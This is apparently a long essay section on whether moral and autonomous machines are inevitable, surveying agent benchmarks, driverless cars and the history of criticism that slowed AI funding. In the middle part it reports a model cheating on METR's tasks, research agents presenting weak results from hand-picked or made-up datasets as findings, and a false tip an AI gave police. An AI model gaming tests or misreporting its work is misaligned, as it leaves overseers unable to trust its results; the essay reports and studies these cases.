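
1. When people put a machine in a morally serious setting, either they delegate a moral role to it or they do not.
2. If they do, then the delegation must be inevitable as well, and it is not, because many machines are useful in such settings without having a moral role.
3. If they do not, there is nothing new to discuss, since hospitals already contain microwaves and coffee machines.
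4. So nobody has shown that machines with moral reasoning are inevitable.

Their example of a useful machine with no moral role is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech associated with a heart attack. It shows the result to the operator. Lives depend on what happens next, but the operator alone makes the decision and is fully responsible for it.

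Corti shows that a machine can be used in a serious setting without being given the decision. But the founders only had to claim that some such machines would be given a moral role, and one machine that merely advises is no evidence against that. Corti may not remain just an adviser, either. If operators found that it was usually right when they disagreed with it, they might start deferring to it, and Corti would then be deciding in practice, as SCHUFA's credit scores can.

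Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that machine ethicists must find better reasons for building moral machines, and that until they do, there should be a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", though academics could go on studying them. They worry partly that the word "moral" misleads customers into thinking that a robot cares about them, when "safe" would be the honest description. The moratorium would do little to slow the development of autonomous agents, because a company could drop the claim and sell the same robot. Customers might be less misled, but the robot would make the same decisions as before.

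### Replies from machine ethicists

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply by eight researchers, who often disagreed with one another. Fabio Fossa argued that Corti is the wrong kind of example because it is not autonomous. It would become relevant if an emergency service automated the operators' whole job, because the machine would then take over the moral judgement that operators use.

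Fossa thinks people who automate such a task have three options. They can forbid the technology, build it with no sensitivity to the moral side of the task, or try to build that sensitivity in. He prefers the last. A machine could also stop and wait for a person whenever it encountered a moral problem, but he expects it would lose much of its appeal. He accepts that people always make the first decision about whether to automate, but thinks it naive to expect them to make it on purely moral grounds.

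Other contributors made predictions about what people will need, rather than what they will build. Susan and Michael Anderson, who were among the founders of machine ethics, had foreseen an inevitable need for machine ethics because companies were already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter morally. They said that people may still want to keep some decisions from machines, for example where there is no agreement about what is right. Adam Poulsen expected moral machines to become necessary in healthcare because there are too few human carers. Neither prediction shows that anyone will build moral machines, because people often go without what they need.

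Erica Neely and Alejandro Rosas tied their forecasts of moral machines to human-level AI, so on both accounts moral machines are no more certain to arrive than human-level AI is. Neely thought a machine for one narrow purpose, such as Corti, could do without moral agency, but a general-purpose machine would face too many kinds of situations for a person to supervise each one. She found it implausible that development would come to a "hard stop" between toasters and general-purpose machines, because people like to find out what they can build and tend to ask only afterwards whether they should have. Rosas thought the robots of 2019 could manage with rules their programmers had worked out in advance, and that robots would need their own moral reasoning only once they could learn about any subject and move around freely.

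Alan Winfield sided with the critics, agreeing that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. But he also said the plea for a halt was premature, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and nobody had begun to develop such machines commercially.

That is harder to maintain now. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical examples might count as an explicit ethical agent if it can adjust to new situations. A large language model that refuses to help with a kind of fraud its makers never considered, and explains why the fraud is wrong, seems close to qualifying. If it does qualify, companies already sell millions of explicit ethical agents. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police suggests that a machine's ability to state a principle is weak evidence that it will apply it.

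### When there is no time to ask

Formosa and Ryan argue that some, but not all, machines that could harm someone should be moral agents. A toaster, for example, only has to be safe. They think safety is not enough when doing nothing would let somebody come to harm, when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else of value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, a machine should make the judgement itself only if leaving it to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

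Their main example is a driverless car that can't avoid a crash. There is no time to consult anyone, so the car has to be built with a way of choosing whom to hit. They described a crude version that counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers towards the smaller number to maximise happiness. They thought engineers could probably build such a car already, and they counted it as a simple explicit ethical agent, but they did not say that anyone should build it.

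The car example shows that a machine must sometimes act without a person, but it shows less clearly that the machine must reason about morality. The car's designers could decide in advance that it should always brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane. The designers would then have made a moral choice, but the car would only be following a safety rule, which would make it an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine. To prove that the car needs moral reasoning, Formosa and Ryan would have to show that no fixed rule works well enough on real roads.

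People can also change the setting so that the problem rarely arises. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls lifts "robot" trains that face no trolley problems, because their shafts keep everyone off the track. Surgical robots stay under the surgeon's continuous control. The reviewer complains that Wallach and Allen neglected such alternatives by building autonomy into their definition of an artificial moral agent. The reviewer also faults them for failing to distinguish machines that have no time to wait for a human, such as those that control power grids, from programs that gather personal data, whose owners have no such excuse for avoiding human oversight.

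Robbins calls a related strategy "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a closed box, so it cannot hit anyone, as a humanoid robot at the sink might. To do the same for driverless cars, a city would need zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that cars could still break down or animals get in, and that keeping driverless cars inside the zones would leave people everywhere else at greater risk from human drivers. If driverless cars are safer, this is a good argument for allowing them outside the zones, but it is about what people should do, and a city that disagreed could still keep its zones.

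Sison and Redín make this their main reply, accusing Formosa and Ryan of a "false inevitability". A driverless car has to decide by itself in an emergency only because people chose to let it onto the road. A parliament could require a person to be in control at all times, just as it can ban shops from selling guns to children. They ask what anyone gains by delegating moral decisions to machines that, however quick, cannot take responsibility for them.

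They also offered evidence that the pressure to build such machines was fading. Fifteen years after Allen and colleagues had written as if artificial moral agents were imminent, none had appeared. Uber and Lyft had sold their driverless-car businesses, and one forecast put the transformation of transport 30 years away. This evidence is now much weaker. By November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week. The number of rides doesn't show that the cars reason about morality, so it supports the prediction that autonomous machines would arrive more than the prediction that moral ones would.

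Their point about choice, which does not depend on that evidence, shows that people could prevent driverless cars, but not that anybody will. Rush hour is easy to predict even though no one is forced to drive to work at eight on a Monday morning. Someone who says that autonomous agents are coming may mean only that people will choose to build them, and the fact that they could choose otherwise does not refute that prediction.

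Machine ethicists may also help to bring about the autonomous machines they predict. Allen and colleagues expected that machines capable of moral decision-making could be used by companies in places that would otherwise be too risky. The Andersons once wrote that society may allow autonomous intelligent machines only if researchers can build in safeguards against unethical behaviour. If so, a hospital that would reject a machine without safeguards may buy one with them. A philosopher who thinks that no machine should choose patients for surgery therefore has a reason not to work on the safeguards. But if the hospital would have bought the machine anyway, her refusal only makes it more dangerous for patients.

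## Whether useful agents need real understanding

A hospital would probably buy a machine that chose patients well even if a philosopher proved that it understood nothing about illness. Anyone who predicts that objections will not stop development assumes that a machine without real understanding can do work people will pay for. Searle granted this, but Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith, and Bender and Koller did not. If they are right, we should expect agents to stall on tasks that need judgement, which means working out what is relevant or good enough when no procedure gives the answer.

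### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It uses the results to estimate each model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a horizon of four hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. The horizon probably overstates how long the same work would take an employee, because the people METR timed were new to the projects.

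METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

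The best models are now hard to measure, partly because only 5 of those 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The cheating doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to grasp what the tasks were for, since students who cheat in exams usually know what exams are for. METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

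Agents that can complete long tasks in METR's tests may not manage equally long tasks in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

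### Choosing the next experiment

A task can be long and still be routine, so time horizons are only indirect evidence about judgement. Dreyfus thought programs could not tell the essential from the accidental, which a scientist has to do whenever she decides which experiment to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested that ability directly.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The model under test only described experiments in words. A second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time. They also gave the problems to 24 experts, with at least two working on each, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

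Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it would need a little over 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

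The models still made mistakes that a good scientist would avoid. The strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck. The models also invented very little. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions using another model, which found no component new to the literature in any of them. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this result is weak support for Lady Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything.

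All eight problems had a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom has. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, this could be chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too. The older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Opus 5.0 was eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 when the scoring method was visible and more than nine times as efficient when it was hidden. If models could improve only by optimizing a score they can see, one would expect the newer model's lead to shrink when the scoring method was hidden.

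### Work that a computer cannot mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They are not typical sceptics, since they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two good papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credit and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

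The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They tested ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or made up, and presented the weak results as findings. They left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Other AI programs had reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats in response but carried on with the same research. Dreyfus would have recognised this failure, and Claude's false tip to the police may have been another of the same sort.

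Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same question in their own way, which might have made them harder to please. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released better models.

But the newer models have fallen short on open-ended work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

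In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Fable 5 therefore does not share the researchers' taste, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the result doesn't show whose taste picks better research.

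Dreyfus would have expected a gap like this, but the way companies train models may also explain it. Companies improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is easy when a computer can check each attempt, as it can with code or a formal proof. It is much harder when nobody will know for years whether a research direction was good. Models may judge badly because they have had little practice that anyone could grade, in which case the gap does not come from a limit on what machines can do.

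### From more code to more software

Programmers have adopted agents more than any other profession, and their work should show whether skill at checkable tasks is enough to make an agent useful. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete code as a developer types led developers to save 40 per cent more changes. Adding interactive agents took the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents took it to 180 per cent.

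Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan reports smaller increases at later stages, 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases. Quartz (2026), reporting on the May version of the paper, put the rise in releases at 20 per cent. With a 30 per cent rise, a team that used to save 100 changes for every 10 releases would now save 280 for every 13.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to steps that people still carry out. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At that value, extra AI adds only a little without extra human effort to match, and at zero it would add nothing.

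A critic could say that people remain the bottleneck because only they understand what the software is for. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan comes close to this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Commenting on Anthropic's data, he predicts that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will do the work in between, which is "hard to formalize but still essential". This sounds like Dreyfus, but Narayanan allows that models may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgement, and he expects a human bottleneck even then.

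The bottleneck may also lie in how companies work. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) says executives told him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, and that this has led to infighting rather than company-wide gains. He blames tools that suit one person working with one AI, whereas companies depend on people working together. Executives' stories are poor evidence for such large numbers. Still, if Mollick is right, releases could catch up once companies reorganise, without any change in what the machines understand.

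Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The hours people have for apps each day seem to limit total use, whether people or machines write the apps.

AI appears to have sped up the improvement of at least one company's models. METR, which had unusual access to study AI research at Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR (2026)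 also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, could fully automate such research. If METR's estimate is right, agents with imperfect judgement can help double the pace of difficult research as long as people supply the judgement they lack.

### Driverless cars and a closed freeway

A driverless car cannot wait for a person's judgement at every junction. Traffic consists largely of people reacting to one another, so it resembles the systems that Landgrebe and Smith said no one could model well enough. If they were right that a machine needs such a model to cope as people do, driverless cars should crash more than human drivers do.

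Waymo's driverless cars seem to crash less often than human drivers. The company analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 and, according to Fortune, found that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but an error would have to be very large to reverse that result. The cars do this without an accurate model of everyone on the road, much as people prepare for a hurricane without an accurate model of the storm.

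The failures of November 2026 fit Dreyfus's argument better. Several Waymo cars drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. But almost any driver who sees police cars blocking the road knows to stop, even if she has never seen it before. Turing's driver needed the same kind of sense when a signal showed red and green together.

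Both findings can be true. Driverless cars may be safer overall because they avoid the many ordinary crashes caused by drinking or phone use, yet still fail in situations that wouldn't confuse a person. The total risk probably matters more to a passenger, but it may not to a regulator, because people forgive mistakes they can imagine making themselves. Kapoor and colleagues mention resistance to driverless cars as an example of people protecting the status quo from a technology that is safer than human drivers.

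Humanoid robots in homes would be a harder test than self-driving cars. A freeway has lanes, signs and traffic moving in one direction, and most of what happens on it has happened many times before. A robot tidying a stranger's kitchen would have to tell a child's drawing from waste paper, and know that a cracked mug had belonged to someone's late father. Dreyfus would expect the robot to fail however agile it was, because nothing in the kitchen would matter to it. It might still be useful if it asked before throwing things away, but its owner would soon tire of it if it asked about everything.

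### What buyers pay for

People have begun to use agents for their own errands. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans and, according to Fortune, opened them on 2 December to anyone paying $20 a month. Meta offers a rival called Muse. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg's claim that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, though some of them may never have let Muse buy anything.

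Price gives companies a stronger motive. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, while an average expert's run cost $9,123. A manager who can get better experiments for about a thirtieth of the money is unlikely to ask whether the model understands them. Investors seem to expect many managers to make that choice, since Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, calls a "blockbuster IPO".

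Demand of this kind is good evidence that buyers don't insist on proof of understanding, but weaker evidence that they don't care about understanding, because many may believe the agents already have it. People credited even ELIZA with intelligence, and a modern agent is far more convincing. Someone who lets Muse answer emails from her mother may assume that it has some idea of what a mother is. If she came to doubt that, she might go back to answering them herself, even though Muse's replies had been fine.

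Demand also does not prove that agents do the work well. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, divides the market into coding, where the work can be checked automatically, and everything else, where buyers cannot measure what they are buying. A company soon notices if its agent writes programs that crash, but it may take years to notice that an agent's fluent market reports have led it to open shops in the wrong towns. Sales are therefore fairly good evidence that coding agents work, but much weaker evidence that agents that write strategy do.

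This weakens one step in the argument that objections will not stop development. Buyers may well pay only for useful work, but when they can't check the work, they can be wrong about whether it is useful. If the critics are right about judgement, some of today's demand rests on a mistake and could fall as buyers discover it.

### Results that would favour the critics

The gap on open-ended tasks would be strong evidence for Dreyfus if it remained after engineers had ruled out a shortage of graded work as the cause. Suppose a company paid thousands of experts to grade many kinds of open-ended work and trained a model on the grades. It could then test the model on a kind of problem the training had not covered, where Dreyfus and Dreyfus expected networks to do badly. If the model still chose poor questions and kept pursuing dead ends, while a graduate student with far less practice did not,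 a shortage of graded work would not explain the difference. If the model did as well as the student, the critics would need other evidence that it lacked judgement.

An easier test is already under way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models. One more round of rejections would prove little, because models have been changing so fast. But if expert graders kept rejecting the agents' papers for the same reasons for several years, while scores on checkable tasks kept doubling, it would become hard to believe that the problem would go away with time.

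Waymo's engineers can teach its cars about closed freeways and police roadblocks, but the cars may still fail in situations no one anticipated. If such failures become rarer with each year of driving, the cars are acquiring something that serves the same purpose as common sense. If new kinds of failure keep appearing at the same rate, then learning has the same problem Dreyfus found in lists of rules, which is that there are always more exceptions.

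Even a permanent gap would limit agents more than it would stop them. People chose the eight problems in TasteVal and decided how to score them, and an agent then found better experiments than the experts did. Many employers can divide work this way and would benefit from it. The card company could let its computer watch for thieves and keep a few clerks to hear the occasional customer explain a drive to California. The hospital would benefit less, because so much of its choice depends on judgement.

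## Whether criticism has slowed AI before

Researchers have lost funding before because machines lacked judgement. In the 1960s, translation programs failed on sentences a child would understand, for reasons a philosopher had already explained. In 1966 a committee advised the US government that machine translation was not worth its cost, and most of the funding ended. This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the view that philosophical objections make no difference to development.

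### The box in the pen

The philosopher was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. According to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), he became the first full-time paid researcher in machine translation in 1951, at MIT. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that worldwide spending on this research rose from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958. The US Office of Naval Research paid him to visit the research groups and assess their work.

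In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) objected to one goal, machine translation as good as a qualified person's with nobody correcting the result. He imagined a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

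Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, thought a machine could settle what a word meant by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers. Nothing in the story mentions the size of toy boxes, so a machine could read every word and still not know what the word meant. When his colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he called the idea "utterly chimerical", because in a sense people know infinitely many facts. Someone who sees eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious plan for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

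Ellis (1959), in *Human Translateability Test*, read the sentence about the box to eight people without the story, along with "The inkstand was in the pen." Some of them were puzzled too, and one asked whether "pen" meant a writing pen or a pig-pen. This doesn't weaken Bar-Hillel's argument, since he had supplied the story. Another listener protested that an inkstand couldn't be in a pen, which is the kind of reasoning about size that Bar-Hillel said machines lacked.

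Bar-Hillel had shown that a dictionary and a grammar were not enough, and he knew of no way to supply the rest. But he went further and claimed to have almost proved that the goal was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He had been more careful seven years earlier, when he wrote that success would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that became much more efficient by learning, or a combination of the two (Bar-Hillel, 1953). Engineers eventually used the combination. Today's language models can correctly translate the story about Little John without being given a list of toy box sizes.

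### ALPAC and the money for translation

*Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (Bar-Hillel, 1959) told the Navy early on that full automation was an unreasonable aim. Yet in June 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics reported that five government agencies planned to raise their spending on machine translation from $2.1 million to $3.2 million. An official of the National Bureau of Standards had given the committee much the same criticism as Bar-Hillel, saying that a machine would need the information a person gathers over a lifetime and that storing it would be too expensive for many decades. He wanted researchers to continue with more modest goals.

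The agencies did not all keep to these plans. The Air Force, the largest funder, had planned to spend $1.5 million in the following year but spent $927,000, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966). In 1964 it spent more than $2 million. The CIA more than doubled its annual support for the project at Georgetown University in 1960. It is hard to see the effect of a philosophical argument in these changes in funding.

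ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, first met in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. It began by asking whether the government needed more translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. That service charged $16 per thousand English words. The Air Force's machine translations, which people corrected afterwards, cost $36 per thousand Russian words and were worse. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

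None of these findings is philosophical. ALPAC did not call machine translation impossible, and admitted that it might arrive suddenly, though the committee thought this very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who believed good translation would have to wait until machines could "understand" the text. The committee wanted that research to continue for the sake of science, and endorsed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on using computers to study language.

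Bar-Hillel did not appear before the committee, but at least one member knew his argument well. Oettinger (1963) had written that he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's "acid critique". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, adds that Oettinger and another member, David Hays, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. That disappointment alone might have made them sceptical.

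The committee also rejected half of Bar-Hillel's advice. He thought that translation centres in which a machine wrote drafts and a person corrected them had a serious chance of becoming a commercial reality. ALPAC found that correcting a draft could take as long as translating from scratch. It preferred to have computers print glossaries for human translators. In a German test, translators needed on average 66 per cent more time without a glossary. If the committee had followed Bar-Hillel throughout, it might have recommended more money for practical machine translation.

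Hutchins writes that ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the field almost shameful. But he thinks people can exaggerate its impact. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended before the report appeared, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Projects continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

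The agencies had read or heard Bar-Hillel's argument by 1960 and kept funding the research. They stopped after years of poor translations, when they also learned that human translators were plentiful and cheap. The argument may still have mattered indirectly, because an objection of this kind can persuade funders to stop after a poor result when they might otherwise conclude that the researchers need more money. Bar-Hillel gave a reason to think that more money would not help soon, and warned that the last 20 per cent of the problem would take many times the effort of the first 80.

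### Dreyfus's report and Papert's reply

Dreyfus's case against AI was much more philosophical, and it had less effect on funding. RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, hired him to evaluate the AI research that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led there. Both men vigorously criticised his report, but RAND released it in 1965 over their objections, as Brey describes. Dreyfus taught at MIT, and he recalled that his colleagues in AI there dared not be seen having lunch with him. Weizenbaum, who disagreed with his views, made a point of eating with him in public.

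The longest reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus ran together:

1. There is a limit somewhere to what computers can do.
2. AI research has stagnated.
3. The limit lies not far beyond what programs can do already.

Papert answered that the first claim doesn't help a researcher unless someone says where the limit is. He denied the second, comparing AI with aviation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specialised problems, so an outsider who counted only finished aeroplanes might think progress had stopped.

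Papert's best point, about the third claim, was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus recognised no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus had also emphasised that a chess program lost to a child in 1960, but a newer program beat him while one of his papers was in press.

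The later history of chess and translation shows that Papert was right about what computers could do. But leading researchers had promised too much, as Dreyfus argued. According to Brey, Simon predicted in 1965 that by 1985 computers would be able to do any task that people could do.

No funder is known to have withdrawn money because of Dreyfus. Defense Department officials could read his report, but they could also watch a chess program win. The department continued to pay for much of the work at MIT, and AI kept growing.

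### A book of proofs about neural networks

The year after his reply to Dreyfus, Papert became a critic himself when he and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of the neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University had championed. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold.

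Suppose a perceptron has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two lamps is lit. With both lamps off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each lamp alone must produce a "yes", so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes" when both lamps are lit. No choice of weights avoids this. Minsky and Papert proved related limits for more elaborate perceptrons, for example on telling whether a figure is in one piece.

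A second layer solves the lamp problem. One unit detects that at least one lamp is lit, another detects that both are, and a third outputs "yes" if the first unit is on and the second is off. In 1969 researchers had no widely known, practical way to train such layers. Minsky and Papert judged that extensions of the perceptron would prove "sterile", but they did not prove it mathematically.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes the usual story that researchers gave up neural networks because Minsky and Papert's proofs showed the networks were a dead end. He argues that this "official" history resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own authorities and its own way of allocating resources. Researchers interpreted the state of the field differently, and they rewrote its history when networks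 returned in the late 1980s.

The controversy he studied began in the late 1950s, well before the book, so the book can't have started the decline by itself. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that he quotes Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research official, on how much more ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, spent on symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. If symbolic AI already had most of the money, the proofs may mainly have given its supporters a good reason for a choice they had already made. Back-propagation, a training method that became widely known in 1986, made networks with several layers practical. Papert had complained that Dreyfus never asked what larger computers might do, and readers of *Perceptrons* could have asked what larger networks might do.

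### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which paid for most university research in AI, asked the mathematician James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to review the field. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he approved of automating industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He was much harsher about work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots. He thought the field's discoveries had fallen far short of what researchers had promised, and counted machine translation among the worst disappointments.

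Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion: as a problem gets larger, the number of possibilities outgrows what any computer can handle. Williams's review of Dreyfus in The New York Review of Books gives an example from checkers. If a player has five possible moves on average, the next twenty moves can go in more ways than there are microseconds in a year. John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about this from the beginning. They had, and so they wrote programs that searched selectively, but in 1973 those programs still worked mostly on small problems.

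The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a few universities. The arguments about robots changed little over the next ten years, but the research recovered in 1983, when the government began a large computing programme, partly because it feared falling behind Japan.

Researchers call such declines in funding and interest AI winters. In the United States the winter of the 1970s also had a political cause, because Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military use. A second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs built on experts' rules, and found them expensive to keep up to date. The market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. The Dreyfus brothers had predicted in 1986 that such programs would never equal experts, but customers were reacting to the cost.

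| Critic | Main ground | Who acted | Effect on money | What happened to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel | Translation requires knowledge of the world | US agencies, after ALPAC's advice | Most US funding ended after 1966 | Programs that learn from text translate well |
| Dreyfus | Rules cannot capture human skill | Some researchers, years later | None known | A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997; judgement is still uneven |
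| Minsky and Papert | Proofs about simple networks | Funders and researchers, many of whom already preferred symbolic AI | Disputed | Networks with more layers can do it |
| Lighthill | Unmet promises and the combinatorial explosion | Science Research Council | British funding fell for about ten years | Programs search well in many fields; general-purpose robots took far longer |

Funders acted when they did not get what they had paid for. Technical arguments helped to explain the failure, and one of them came from a philosopher, Bar-Hillel. Searle's Chinese room argument, which does not predict that machines will fail at anything, appeared in 1980, at the start of a boom. This supports the view that an objection about real understanding does little by itself to slow a field. Other possibility objections may still slow development, as Bar-Hillel's probably helped to do.

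### Changes of direction and lost time

Critics can also change what researchers work on. Brey holds that many influential AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism seriously and applied his ideas. The best examples come from work on situated action, in which a program responds to its surroundings instead of planning everything from an internal map. In the 1980s, Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT drew on Heidegger in writing a program that played a video game this way.

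The case of Rodney Brooks, whose robots also worked without maps, is a reason not to give philosophers too much credit. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he acknowledged that his approach resembled work inspired by Heidegger, but said that his own came purely from engineering. Engineers who repeatedly face a problem may solve it without reading the philosopher who described it. Symbolic AI eventually lost its dominance, as Dreyfus had hoped, but largely to neural networks, which he had also expected to fail.

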